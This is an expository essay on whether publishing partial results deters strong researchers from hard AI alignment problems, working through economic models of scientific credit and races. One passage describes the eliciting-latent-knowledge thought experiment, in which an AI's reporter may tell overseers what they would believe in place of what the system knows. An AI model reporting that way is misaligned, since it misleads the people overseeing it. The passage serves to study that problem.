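# Does publishing partial results keep strong researchers away from hard alignment problems?

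## The question and the ideas it rests on

Researchers rarely solve a large scientific problem in one step. Someone solves one stage and publishes it, and others take up the next. A partial result is an advance that solves one stage of a larger problem. Sharing means publishing each partial result as soon as one has it, while withholding means keeping it back and carrying on alone. The conventional view among economists of science is that sharing speeds progress, because it spares others from repeating the work and lets the whole field start on the next stage immediately.

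In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), Bergstrom, Foster and Song questioned this view. They agreed that sharing would speed a problem's solution if every scientist had to stay with the problem to the end. But scientists choose what to work on. Each has an outside option, meaning whatever she gives up by working on this problem instead of something else. Some may take the credit for the easy stages and then leave, though they would have stayed to the end if they could publish only the complete solution. In the paper's economic model, losing these scientists can delay the solution by more time than sharing saves.

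The same worry could apply to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Several central alignment problems have no known solution, and researchers publish partial results on them. Whether sharing these results has the same effect in alignment depends partly on how alignment researchers earn credit, and the theory of scientific credit was developed around older sciences.

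### The priority rule and credit

The priority rule is the convention that credit for a result goes to whoever publishes it first. Newton and Leibniz fought over calculus because each wanted recognition as its discoverer, and under this rule the other would get little credit.

According to *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996), a scientific community rewards only the winner of a race because outsiders can inspect a finished result but cannot see how hard a scientist worked. The explanation draws on a 1994 article by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David. A payment for effort would go to anyone who claimed to have tried, and a fixed fee for entering the race would weaken the incentive in much the same way. If there were prizes for second and third place, a losing team could copy the winner's paper and claim to have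 been a week away from the result. Universities also pay a salary, nominally for teaching, so that losing a race does not ruin anyone.

The rule also encourages scientists to disclose results, because they can claim the prize only by making their findings public. But Barba Navaretti and colleagues noted that scientists are reluctant to share partial results when rivals might use them to reach the more important ones. In their example from industry, a group at Bell Laboratories made the first point-contact transistor in late December 1947. By one historical estimate, perhaps twenty-five other organisations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible. The inventors, Bardeen and Brattain, wanted to secure priority with a paper in the *Physical Review*, but the company needed time to understand the device for its patent applications and kept the discovery secret for about seven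 months.

Credit is the recognition a researcher gets for a published result, along with the jobs and funding that follow. Dasgupta and David called reputation among colleagues the fundamental "currency" of academic science, and Gans and Murray (2013) adopted the phrase in *Credit History*, their study of how scientists organise their work. Theorists often assume that the winner of a race to a result gets all the credit.

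That assumption is too stark, at least in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams had independently worked out the shape of the same molecule before a competitor's results came out. The losing team's paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner's, or 44 percent of the pair's total. The 822 structural biologists who answered a survey by Hill and Stein predicted a larger citation penalty of 59 percent, and the expected penalty is presumably what affects someone's decision to enter a race.

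The division of citations also depended on reputation. When a high-reputation laboratory beat a little-known one, it received 65 percent of the pair's citations; when the little-known laboratory won, it received 46 percent. So an established researcher has less to fear from coming second, which matters for any argument about who stays in a race and who leaves. Structural biology is unusually tidy, though, because each molecule has one right answer and everyone can tell when two teams have found the same thing.

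### The norm of open science

Scientists also feel an obligation to publish, apart from what they gain by it. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described findings as the common property of the scientific community, with the discoverer keeping only a right to recognition. Secrecy violates this norm. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Later generations admired his talent but faulted him for not publishing, and Merton quoted Aldous Huxley's judgement that such a man is "selfish and anti-social".

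David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, gave the practical case for the norm of open publication. Publishing openly lets other people check a finding quickly, reduces duplicated effort, and makes the finding available to people with skills or equipment that the discoverer lacks. In his account, the norm and the priority rule support each other, because the prospect of credit for being first sets off races that lead to rapid disclosure. He granted that races also produce uncooperative behaviour. His argument gives good reason to think that sharing lets more people work on the next stage, while Bergstrom and colleagues ask whether those people will want to work on it.

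Yitang Zhang's work on the twin prime conjecture is a clear example of sharing a partial result. The conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly 2. In April 2013 Zhang, then a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, submitted a proof that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70 million. Gans and Murray observed that he could instead have kept the result to himself and lowered the bound alone, which would have brought him all the credit for a larger advance, or brought in collaborators. After he published, other mathematicians raced to publish small improvements, and Terence Tao then organised an open online collaboration on the problem. By July they had lowered the bound to 5,414. Zhang did not suffer from this, since every improvement made his own step look more important.

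The bound later fell to 246 and stayed there for about twelve years. On 31 August 2026 Julia Stadlmann, a mathematician at Oxford, lowered it to 240. Three days later the start-up Axiom, building on her work, reached 212 with an AI system, and within hours OpenAI announced a proof of 186 by its model GPT-6, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026). *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) placed OpenAI at the centre of a controversy over the episode. Sharing helped the mathematics advance, as David would predict, but Stadlmann's record lasted only three days, which may discourage researchers from putting years into the next such problem.

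### What makes an alignment problem hard

Plenty of alignment work is laborious but not hard in the relevant sense. For example, developers who want a chatbot to refuse requests for help with credit-card fraud know how to begin, by training it on many examples of refusal, and how to score the result, by sending it such requests and counting the refusals.

Bergstrom and colleagues were interested in problems that everyone agrees are important but no one knows how to solve, so diligence alone is not enough. Hard alignment problems fit this description, and researchers usually also lack an agreed test of success. The Bergstrom model does not include this second difficulty. In the model, the first scientist to solve the problem receives a fixed reward, which is possible only if her colleagues can recognise a solution.

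One such problem concerns AI systems that hold information their overseers lack. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described it in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge", using a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system's internal computations may well register that the diamond is gone, but the people watching the screen see nothing wrong. The task is to train a second component, a "reporter", that uses what the system internally represents to answer whether the diamond is still there.

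Two very different reporters would score perfectly if trained the obvious way, on cases where people know the right answer. One reports what the system represents, and the other reports what a person watching the footage would believe. They disagree only where the footage fools people, so people can't label those cases correctly. For the same reason, a researcher can test a proposed solution only on cases where humans can check the answer, and the reporter isn't needed for those.

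A partial result on this problem might be a technique that reads the internal activity of a small language model and recovers correct answers to questions whose answers the researchers already have. It might also be a counterexample that describes how a promising training scheme could still produce the wrong reporter. Either is publishable and could help its author get a job or a grant, but neither measures how much of the problem remains. Mathematicians agree that a bound of 186 is closer to 2 than a bound of 240 is. Alignment researchers have no such scale for the vault problem, so they can reasonably disagree about whether a paper has solved a stage of it or something easier that resembles it.

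### Three separate claims

The suspicion that sharing partial results keeps people away from hard problems combines three claims: that fewer people enter the hard stage, that the strongest people stay out of it, and that the whole problem takes longer to solve. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

A small invented case shows how they come apart. It needs one quantity from Bergstrom and colleagues, scientific capital: a researcher's ability and resources, which set how fast she solves a stage. In their model a researcher's chance of success per unit of time is her capital divided by the difficulty of the stage. That chance stays constant however long she has been trying, which is a fair way to represent a problem with no known method, where years of failure need not bring anyone closer. When several people work on a stage separately, their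 chances add up, so that

expected time to solution = difficulty ÷ total scientific capital of everyone working on it.

Suppose the hard stage has a difficulty of 60. Maria, the strongest researcher in the field, has a scientific capital of 10, and five colleagues have 2 each. If only the full solution is publishable, all six work on the hard stage. Their combined capital is 20, so they can expect it to take three years. Now suppose researchers can share partial results and, for simplicity, that the easy stage takes as long as before. The table shows three possible outcomes.

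| Who works on the hard stage | People | Total capital | Expected time | Claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without sharing: Maria and her five colleagues | 6 | 20 | 3 years | (comparison) |
| The five colleagues leave, and an outsider as strong as Maria joins after reading the published easy stage | 2 | 20 | 3 years | Fewer people enter |
| Maria leaves, and five newcomers with a capital of 2 each join | 10 | 20 | 3 years | The strongest stay out |
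| All six take part, but each first spends a year collecting credit for easy results elsewhere | 6 | 20 | 4 years | The solution comes later |

The last claim depends on the assumption about the easy stage. If sharing had saved two years on the easy stage, the whole problem would still be solved a year sooner, even with the year's delay on the hard stage. A count of participants is therefore weak evidence of delay, and a drop in numbers may be harmless if the people who left would have contributed little.

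A researcher's departure after publishing an easy result is also weak evidence of deterrence. Sharing partial results deters her from a later stage only if she would have worked on that stage if nothing short of a full solution could be published. Many people who leave after an easy stage would never have attempted the hard one under any rule, and sharing at least led them to complete the easy stage.

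Bergstrom and colleagues argue that sharing partial results can delay a solution because it lets people collect credit for the easy stages and skip the hard one. Other theorists think sharing speeds up work on even hard problems, provided that the credit for each stage matches its difficulty. A third view is that sharing draws people in, because each published stage leaves later researchers with less to do before they can start, such as learning the methods or equipping a team.

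## The case that sharing drives researchers away from the hard stage

Bergstrom and colleagues made their argument with a game-theoretic model, which they posted as a preprint in 2016 and appear never to have published in a journal. They first worked out who joins a race to solve a problem with a single stage, then divided the problem into stages with a reward for each. They supported their claim about delay with one worked example, which shows that such a delay can happen, but how likely it is depends on how unusual the example is.

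### Who enters a race

In the model, researchers decide simultaneously at the start whether to join. Anyone who joins pays an entry cost, F, for learning the methods or equipping a laboratory. Her chance of success per unit of time is then her capital, h, divided by the problem's difficulty, d. Her time to a solution therefore follows an exponential distribution, with a probability of 1 − e^(−ht/d) that she has solved the problem by time t and an average wait of d/h. If time is measured in years, someone with a capital of 10 who works alone on a problem of difficulty 15 waits a year and a half on average and has a 49 percent chance of success in the first year.

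When several people race, let H be their combined capital. The first solution arrives after d/H years on average, and each racer's chance of being first is her share of the capital, h/H. The winner receives a reward, V, and everyone else receives nothing. For as long as the race lasts, each racer also gives up her outside option, worth x per year for each unit of her capital. Her expected payoff from joining is therefore

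U = V(h/H) − hx(d/H) − F.

The first term is the reward multiplied by her chance of winning it. The second is the outside income she expects to lose while the race goes on, and the third is the entry cost. Her payoff from staying out is zero, so she joins unless U is negative.

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see who joins. Between them, the racers lose xd in outside income however many of them there are, because a larger group loses more per year but finishes proportionally sooner. That leaves V − xd of the reward, and each racer can expect a share of it equal to her share of the capital. So a researcher joins if

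h/H ≥ F/(V − xd).

Everyone gives up the same amount to enter, but a stronger researcher expects a larger share of the reward. Researchers therefore enter in order of strength, starting with the strongest. Each new entrant reduces the others' shares, and entry stops when the next researcher's share would be worth less than what she would give up to enter.

Bergstrom and colleagues illustrated this with three scholars who could try to decode symbols from an Australian cave. The reward is 20, the difficulty 5, the outside option 1 and the entry cost 4, so a scholar needs about 27 percent of the racers' total capital to break even. Alice has a capital of 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4. If Alice and Bob race, both exceed that share, and Carol stays out because she would hold only 21 percent. Alice and Carol would also be a stable pair, because Carol would hold 29 percent and Bob would hold only 26 percent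 if he joined.

To choose between these two outcomes, Bergstrom and colleagues compared how much each researcher would lose by making the wrong choice. Bob would lose only 0.05 by racing against Alice and Carol, while Carol would lose 0.84 by racing against Alice and Bob. Bob would also give up more than Carol by wrongly staying out. By this criterion, which game theorists call risk dominance, Alice and Bob race. They proved that the model always has exactly one risk-dominant outcome, in which researchers with capital above some cut-off race and the rest stay out.

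### A problem in two stages

In the staged version, each stage has its own reward, difficulty and entry cost. When someone publishes the solution to a stage, everyone can start on the next one, including people who didn't work on the previous one. Researchers can leave after any stage, unlike in an earlier model by Banerjee and colleagues, where they had to continue to the end.

In the worked example, a bacterium has spread from songbirds to domestic ducks and geese. Stage one is to find the mutations responsible by sequencing the bacterium's genome. Stage two is to work out how those mutations work biochemically. Two microbiologists could attempt this, Daniela with a capital of 10 and Elton with a capital of 6. Stage one has a reward of 60 and an entry cost of 1, and stage two has a reward of 30 and an entry cost of 6. Each stage has a difficulty of 15, and x is 1 for both researchers.

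With sharing, Daniela and Elton both take part in stage one. The reward minus lost outside income is 60 − 15 = 45, so a researcher needs only about 2 percent of the capital to justify the entry cost of 1. In stage two, the reward minus lost income is only 30 − 15 = 15 and the entry cost is 6, so a researcher needs 6/15, or 40 percent. Elton has 6/16, or 37.5 percent. His expected payoff from staying would be 15 × 0.375 − 6 = −0.375, so he leaves and Daniela finishes alone. On average, stage one takes 15/16 of a year and stage two takes 15/10 years, for a total of 2.44 years.

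Now suppose only a complete solution is publishable. Each researcher has to solve both stages privately, and whoever finishes first receives the full 90. Elton will probably lose this race too, but he has about a 0.32 probability of winning. His expected reward of 28.5 covers the 13.9 of outside income he loses and the combined entry costs of 7, leaving him 7.6. So both researchers stay until one of them finishes, which takes 2.31 years on average.

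Elton stays in this case because two-thirds of the reward is for stage one, and he can collect that part only by finishing stage two. When he can publish stage one separately, he no longer has a reason to work on the poorly rewarded second stage.

Sharing still saves time. If Daniela and Elton shared their results and both worked on both stages, they would need only 1.88 years. Withholding adds 0.44 years because each has to solve stage one without the other's help. Elton's departure adds 0.56 years. The slowdown in the example is the difference between these two delays, about six weeks.

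Left to themselves, Daniela and Elton would both publish stage one immediately. Once Daniela has solved it, Elton has a 0.4 chance per year of solving it too and taking the credit of 60, so she would lose an expected 24 for each year she kept her result secret. Secrecy would give her a head start on stage two, but by the paper's formula that is worth only 10 a year. Elton would lose even more by waiting, since Daniela is the faster rival. The comparison is therefore between two customs or rules about what counts as publishable, and has little to do with either researcher's private choice. In general, a researcher in the model publishes quickly if the stage she has solved is valuable or easy, if her rivals are strong, or if she is weak herself. A strong researcher with weak rivals has the most reason to keep a result secret.

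### How special the example is

Bergstrom and colleagues wrote that too few people enter "hard stages", but in their example the two stages are equally difficult. Stage two drives Elton away because its reward is half as large and its entry cost is six times as large. Greater difficulty could have the same effect. With an entry cost of 5, raising the difficulty of stage two from 15 to 17 would also make him leave. In every case, the decision depends on whether the reward is large enough for the stage's difficulty and entry cost.

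The outcome is also sensitive to small changes in the entry cost of stage two. Bergstrom and colleagues gave an earlier version of the example in the same paper, with an entry cost of 5 instead of 6. In that version, Elton stays for both stages and sharing is clearly faster. The outcome switches at an entry cost of 5.625.

Sharing delays the solution only if Elton's capital also falls within a fairly narrow range. Suppose two researchers face two equally difficult stages, and one of them leaves after the first if results are shared. Let q be the share of the capital held by the one who remains. Sharing then takes (1 + 1/q)d/H years, and withholding, if both stay, takes (2 + 2q(1 − q))d/H years. Withholding is faster only if q is below 1/√2, or about 71 percent, so the person who leaves must hold more than about 29 percent of the capital. But someone with 40 percent or more wouldn't leave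 in this example. With Daniela's capital fixed at 10, Elton's must therefore lie between about 4.1 and 6.7.

The result also depends on losers getting nothing. If the loser of stage two received just 5 percent of its reward, and the winner 95 percent, Elton would break even and stay, reversing the result. In the structural biology races that Hill and Stein studied, the losing teams received 44 percent of the pair's combined citations. The comparison is loose because those teams had finished the work themselves, which Elton might not have done by the time Daniela published, but he would need much less credit than they received.

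Bergstrom, Foster and Song's (2016) own slides for *Why scientists chase big problems (and why it matters)*, a talk at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, include a counterexample. In this hypothetical case, investigators must find first the cause and then the source of an unknown disease among golfers in Louisiana. A team from the US Centers for Disease Control has a capital of 12, and a team from Louisiana State University has 5. Each stage has a reward of 30 and a difficulty of 15, and the entry costs are 4 and 8.

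If only a full solution counts, the university team stays out because it would lose about 10 by entering. With sharing, it joins stage one for a small expected gain and leaves before stage two. By the model's formula, the two stages then take 2.13 years on average, more than four months less than the 2.5 years the stronger team would take alone. Like Elton, anyone watching this race would see a team publish an easy result and leave before the hard part, even though sharing deterred nobody here.

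The model therefore supports the claim that sharing can delay a solution, but gives little reason to think it usually does. Bergstrom and colleagues also cited as evidence a field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani in which more people took part when partial results stayed hidden.

### Whether society loses by the delay

A faster solution may not be better for society, because a second racer gives up other work and adds entry costs. Bergstrom and colleagues calculated social welfare with and without sharing as the discounted benefit of the solution, minus the entry costs and the discounted value of the other work the racers would have done. In the Daniela and Elton example, a complete solution is worth 100 a year to society from then on, the discount rate is 0.5 a year, and society's costs are the same as the researchers' own. The paper reports a welfare of 51.03 with sharing and 55.28 without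 it.

These two totals are not comparable because they count the racers' lost work differently. The total for sharing subtracts the lost work year by year, as society bears it during the race. It also discounts the work lost in stage two only to the beginning of that stage, which makes sharing look slightly worse than it should. The total for withholding adds up the lost work over the whole race and subtracts it in one lump when the solution arrives. That lump averages 37.0, which discounting to the start of the race reduces to 9.6. If the same lost work were discounted year by year, it would come to 19.4.

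The next table treats lost work as a running cost in both cases and discounts it to the start of the race. As in the paper, entry costs are not discounted. Except for the last row, the figures are recalculated from the paper's parameters, and Bergstrom and colleagues did not publish them.

| | With sharing | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time to solution | 2.44 years | 2.31 years |
| Discounted benefit | 77.8 | 78.8 |
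| Discounted value of lost work | 16.0 | 19.4 |
| Entry costs | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Welfare, recalculated | 53.8 | 45.5 |
| Welfare, as published | 51.03 | 55.28 |

Sharing comes out well ahead when both cases are calculated the same way. It also ranks first if the lost work is subtracted as a lump sum in both cases, at 62.5 against 55.3 for withholding. The earlier solution adds only about 1 in discounted benefit, and to get it society loses 6 on Elton's entry into stage two and another 3.3 of the racers' other work.

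Withholding ranks ahead of sharing once the solution is worth more than about 900 a year, instead of 100. Sharing delays the solution whatever its value, because the delay depends only on the entry decisions. Someone who believes that solving alignment is worth vastly more than the researchers' other possible work would therefore care mainly about the delay, while someone weighing an ordinary scientific problem would probably accept six more weeks so that Elton could work on something else.

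### Which researcher leaves

In the basic model, the person who leaves is always the weaker one, because a weaker researcher faces the same entry cost for a smaller share of the reward. If a stage attracts anybody, it attracts the strongest. Bergstrom and colleagues assumed that the problem would be worth attempting for someone who had it to herself. That assumption would fail if the reward for stage two fell below 21, and Daniela would then leave along with Elton. Otherwise, the basic model supports only the claims that fewer people take part and that the solution can come later, not the claim that sharing keeps the strongest people out.

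This depends on the outside option, x, being the same for everyone per unit of capital. Daniela gives up 10 a year and Elton 6, in proportion to their capital. A distinguished researcher may well have better alternatives than this proportion implies, such as a large laboratory with its own grants or an offer from a company that pays far more for the best people than for good ones.

In Proposition 3, Bergstrom and colleagues let outside options differ between researchers. A researcher's total outside income is hx a year, where x may now vary with h. They proved that the strongest researchers still enter first if this income grows with capital, but not too fast.

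One condition is that outside income must be concave in capital, meaning that each extra unit of capital adds no more outside income than the unit before it. The other is that, between the two weakest people who enter, each extra unit of capital must add less than V/d to outside income. V/d is the expected reward each unit of capital earns in the race, so this means that ability must earn more on the problem than off it.

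Requiring outside income to be concave in capital is quite a strong requirement. If a person with no capital would earn nothing outside, concavity implies that outside income per unit of capital never rises with capital. The proposition then covers only cases in which the strongest researchers' outside options are no better, relative to their ability, than anyone else's.

Both conditions fail if we change only Daniela's outside option in the example, setting it to 1.7 per unit of capital while Elton's stays at 1. She then gives up 17 a year by taking part, and he gives up 6. The difference is 11 a year, or 2.75 for each of her four additional units of capital. Stage one still attracts her because it yields 4 a year per unit, but stage two yields only 2, which is too little.

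Daniela still races for stage one, where she expects to gain about 20.6. In stage two she would lose 1.5 even with no competitor, because the reward of 30 doesn't cover 25.5 of lost outside income and an entry cost of 6. Elton stays because he now has no competitor in stage two and expects to gain 9 from it. But he is slow, taking two and a half years on average. The whole problem takes 3.44 years with sharing.

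If only the full solution counts, Daniela's expected reward is enough to keep her in the race, with a gain of about 15. Elton stays too, and the expected time is 2.31 years, as before. In this case, sharing makes the solution take almost 50% longer. Sharing also leaves society worse off, even at the original stakes and even if Daniela's other work is worth as much to society as it is to her. Welfare on the consistent basis is 33.3 with sharing and 37.0 without.

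In this variant, which is not in the paper, sharing drives away the strongest researcher in the field. Stage two has one person, as in the original example, so a survey that counted participants would find no difference between the two cases, even though the delay is about nine times as long in the variant.

Daniela's outside option has to be a good deal better than Elton's for this to happen. If hers is worth more than 1.6 per unit of capital, she would refuse stage two even if nobody else wanted it. Between 1.36 and 1.6, either of them could end up working on it alone, depending on which one expects the other to stay out. Below 1.36, she stays and Elton leaves, as in the original example. The model takes the value of these alternatives as given, so we would need evidence about the strongest researchers' alternatives to justify worrying about them.

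### Publishing in order to make a rival quit

Elton's departure is a side effect in the Bergstrom model. Daniela publishes stage one to secure the credit, and she would do so even if he intended to stay. Economists who study commercial research have also considered cases where a leader discloses results in order to drive a competitor out.

Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, a 2004 discussion paper that became a journal article in 2008, analyses two firms developing competing products. The leader already has an intermediate result, with a quality between 0 and 1, and the follower is still working towards one. Each firm must then decide whether to pay a development cost, c, to continue. The better a firm's intermediate result, the more valuable its final product is likely to be. If both firms continue, competition reduces the value of each product to a fraction,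 α, of what it would otherwise be.

A firm that expects to be alone should continue if the quality of its intermediate result is at least 2c − 1, where c is the development cost. If it expects a competitor, the quality must be at least 2c/α − 1. With c at 0.6 and α at 0.8, these thresholds are 0.2 and 0.5. A follower with a result of 0.3 would then continue if it thought the leader had given up, and quit if it knew the leader was going on.

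Publishing an intermediate result takes a little effort, so a leader that planned to abandon the project would not bother. A follower that sees a publication can therefore conclude that the leader is committed, and it applies the higher threshold.

Publication also gives the follower useful information. Suppose the follower can use it to close half the gap between the two results. If the leader publishes a 0.6, the follower's 0.3 rises to 0.45, which is still below 0.5, so the follower quits. If the leader publishes a 0.9, the follower's 0.3 rises to 0.6 and it stays in the race. With moderate development costs and fairly weak competition, a leader therefore does best to publish middling results and keep excellent ones secret, unless the follower could learn very little from them.

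Under other conditions, this tactic is less useful to the leader. When development is cheap, nothing will deter the follower, so the leader doesn't publish. When competition is strong and costs are moderate, the follower assumes the leader is continuing whether or not it publishes, so publishing adds nothing. Deterrence works best when development is expensive. In that case, Gill found an equilibrium in which the leader publishes whenever it continues and the follower always quits.

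Gill suggested in a footnote that the analysis also covers academics racing to write papers on similar topics, where disclosure means posting a working paper. That seems reasonable, although the intermediate result earns no credit of its own in this model. An academic who is ahead in the race would get credit for it, which is a further reason to publish.

Gill's model also differs from the Bergstrom model in who leaves. Gill's two firms are equally able, but the follower is behind and has a disappointing intermediate result. A very capable researcher could be in that position through bad luck or a late start. Bergstrom and colleagues, who cited the journal version, attributed premature exits in models of this kind to risk aversion. But the firms in the 2004 paper care only about expected profit, so premature exits don't require risk aversion.

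Later work suggests that a leader has the strongest motive to discourage rivals when the research is hard. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studied two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm continually adjusts its effort and can prove that it has made the first breakthrough without revealing how. Learning of a breakthrough makes a rival work less if it has not yet made its own, but harder if it has.

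A firm will therefore reveal its success only if the rival is probably still stuck. In Kocourek's numerical analysis, firms revealed a breakthrough at once only when breakthroughs took a long time. When research was easy, they kept it secret, since the rival would soon catch up anyway.

Chen and Liu (2024) reached a related conclusion in *Chasing Contests* about a contest in which one competitor is a breakthrough ahead. The organiser can announce the trailing competitor's first breakthrough immediately or only the final result. The trailing competitor keeps trying at least as long when the organiser announces only the final result as when it announces the breakthrough immediately.

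News of a rival's progress can also have the opposite effect. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI company that publishes evidence of a dangerous capability in its own system. A competitor may infer that the company has made a technical advance, and speed up its own research because it still has a chance of catching up. If the lead were insurmountable, Ding noted, the same news would discourage the competitor.

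That result concerns a commercial race to build more capable systems, so it does not carry over directly to people working on an alignment problem. The distinction is still relevant to them, though. A published partial result is more likely to drive other researchers away if it convinces them that its author will finish first, and few partial results will do that on a problem nobody knows how to solve.

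### What withholding does to the people left in the dark

The comparison between Daniela and Elton makes withholding look better than it should in one respect, because both of them know how difficult the problem is and that they can eventually solve it, so years without news don't discourage them. Bergstrom and colleagues listed uncertainty about difficulty as a question for further work, and one of the group soon began studying it.

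*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models two firms that don't know whether the first stage of a project is solvable. Staying in the race costs money, and each firm becomes more pessimistic as time passes without a success. Suppose both firms initially put the chance that the stage is solvable at 50 percent, and each would need a year on average to solve it if it is. If each firm would announce a success immediately, half a year without an announcement lowers that estimate to 27 percent. The firms quit when the estimate becomes too low to justify the cost of continuing.

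Song and Zhao found a single symmetric equilibrium with three phases. A firm that solves the stage early publishes the solution, because its rival will not quit soon and might claim the credit. A firm that solves it later keeps the solution secret, hoping the discouraged rival will quit. A firm that has not solved it after long enough gives up. A rival that quits may therefore be abandoning a stage that someone has already solved, and publication would have kept the rival working.

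Very large rewards for the complete solution can make such secrecy worse. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can use an interim breakthrough to develop a final product faster. In this model, excessively strong rewards for winning discourage firms from disclosing their breakthroughs and slow innovation overall. Paying only for the full solution keeps Elton at work because he knows the problem is solvable. If he doubted that, years of silence from Daniela might persuade him to leave.

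## The case that sharing speeds hard problems when credit matches difficulty

In the Daniela and Elton example, withholding wastes little time because only two people duplicate each other's work. With many researchers and many stages, the waste can be enormous. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018, the extended version of a 2014 paper) works out how it grows. It also finds that selfish researchers will share voluntarily if the credit for each stage roughly matches its difficulty. Someone who accepts this can reply to Bergstrom and colleagues that Elton leaves because the credit is badly divided, and that the remedy is to divide it better and keep sharing.

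### How much time withholding can waste

Banerjee and colleagues called their model the treasure-hunt game because solving one clue unlocks the next. In its simplest version, the stages form a line, and each carries a fixed amount of credit, awarded under the priority rule. A researcher who solves a stage chooses when to publish her solution. Until she does, she can work on the next stage while everyone else is still working on the one she solved. Solution times are random in the same way as in the Bergstrom model, and a researcher's speed is again her ability divided by the stage's difficulty.

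Suppose n equally able researchers face m stages, each of which would take one of them a year on average. If they share their results, they all work on the same stage at once, and the project takes m/n years on average. If all the credit goes to whoever solves the last stage, everyone keeps her results secret and has to solve every stage herself, so the project ends when the luckiest researcher finishes all m. With enough stages, even she needs a time roughly proportional to m, however many rivals she has. Withholding therefore multiplies the completion time by a factor proportional to the number of researchers.

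The paper gives only this rate of growth, but exact figures follow from its assumptions. Ten researchers facing ten stages need one year if they share and about 5.7 years if they don't. A hundred researchers need a tenth of a year if they share and about 3.9 years if they don't, which is nearly forty times as long. Sharing would still be faster if 97 of the hundred left at the start. In Bergstrom and colleagues' example, one departure was enough to make sharing slower, but that example had only two researchers and two stages.

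Keeping partial results secret wastes the most time on duplicated work when a problem has many stages of substantial difficulty. If a problem has trivial preliminaries and one very hard stage, researchers who keep the preliminaries secret lose little time, because their chances of solving the hard stage add up whether or not they talk to each other.

### When a selfish researcher publishes

Sharing may help the project but hurt the researcher who shares. To see when sharing benefits that researcher, suppose two equally able researchers are working on a project with two stages, p and q, where q is twice as hard as p. The credit is Rp for p and Rq for q. One researcher has just solved p.

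If she publishes, she collects Rp and has an even chance of winning Rq, so she expects Rp + Rq/2.

If she withholds, she works on q while her rival is still working on p. The rival's task is half as hard, so she finishes q before the rival finishes p only one time in three. When that happens she collects Rp + Rq. Otherwise the rival publishes p and takes the credit for it, and the two of them race for q on equal terms. Her expected credit from withholding is therefore

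(1/3)(Rp + Rq) + (2/3)(Rq/2) = Rp/3 + 2Rq/3.

Publishing is better if 4Rp > Rq, where Rp and Rq are the credit for p and q. If p earns 10 units of credit and q earns 30, the researcher expects 25 from publishing and 23.3 from withholding. If q earns 50, she expects 35 from publishing and 36.7 from withholding, so she withholds. Banerjee and colleagues proved that, whatever the other researcher does, publishing is better above this threshold and withholding is better below it.

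If credit were exactly proportional to difficulty, q would be worth twice as much as p. Researchers in this example keep sharing until q is worth four times as much, so the credit can be wrong by a factor of two before anyone hides a result.

The general theorem for stages in a line says that sharing is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by withholding while the others share, if for every pair of stages

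credit per unit of difficulty for the earlier stage ≥ α × credit per unit of difficulty for the later stage.

Here α is the strongest researcher's share of everyone's combined ability. Since α is always below 1, exactly proportional credit always satisfies the condition. The strongest researcher sets the limit because she has the most to gain from secrecy. She is quite likely to finish the next stage during her head start, and her rivals are slow to claim the credit for the result she withholds. If one person has 90 percent of the field's ability, credit can depart only slightly from proportional before the condition fails.

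Boyer (2013), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, reached a similar conclusion independently, starting from the history of the laser. In the summer of 1958 the physicists Schawlow and Townes worked out the principle of the laser and published it before building one. They won the patent over Gould, a rival who applied a few months later. But their paper also set off a race among American laboratories, and another physicist, Maiman, built the first working laser in May 1960. Schawlow and Townes might well have built it first if they had kept the idea to themselves.

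In Boyer's model, two equally able scientists work through a chain of steps. If the steps are equally hard and equally rewarded, a scientist gets more credit by publishing each one immediately than by saving everything for the end. With two steps, withholding the first brings more credit if the second is worth more than about twice as much or is more than about twice as easy. The treasure hunt gives the same factor of two, since α is one half when two researchers are equally able, and the factor shrinks when one of them is stronger. In the Bergstrom example, Daniela has 62.5 percent of the capital, so the later stage can be over-credited by a factor of only 1.6 before withholding becomes the better choice.

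Boyer also suggested that researchers might correct uneven credit themselves. Someone whose latest result is too small to be worth publishing alone will combine it with the next one, so published pieces will have roughly similar value. This would make sharing more common than one would expect from the underlying stages, although the smallest results would stay secret for a while.

The theorem holds under narrower conditions when a problem branches, so that researchers can attempt several stages at once. An earlier stage must then earn at least as much credit, relative to its difficulty, as any stage that depends on it. Sharing can also lead everyone to work on the same stage at once, which wastes time if they have different skills. Suppose ten specialists face ten independent stages, and each specialist could solve her own stage in a year, while any of the others would need nine years for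 it. They need five years on average if they all work on the stages one by one, but less than three if each works only on her own. Banerjee and colleagues found that sharing guarantees the shortest expected time on a branching problem only if researchers differ in general ability and not in what they are good at.

### Heesen and Strevens on why scientists share

Even when sharing is an equilibrium, it may not be the only one. With more than two researchers, Banerjee and colleagues could rule out other outcomes only by assuming that some researchers commit to sharing in advance. Proportional credit is then enough if the group's combined ability is at least equal to that of any researcher outside it. They saw something like this in the Polymath project, a series of open online collaborations in mathematics, where a core group agreed to work in public and other mathematicians joined them.

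Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, did not assume the committed group. ("Communism" was Merton's word for the norm of open science.) Heesen instead required that, for every scientist, credit multiplied by speed not rise from one stage to the next, which means that a scientist working through the project alone would earn credit at a steady or falling rate. Under this condition, sharing is the only equilibrium, and anyone who departs from it alone does worse.

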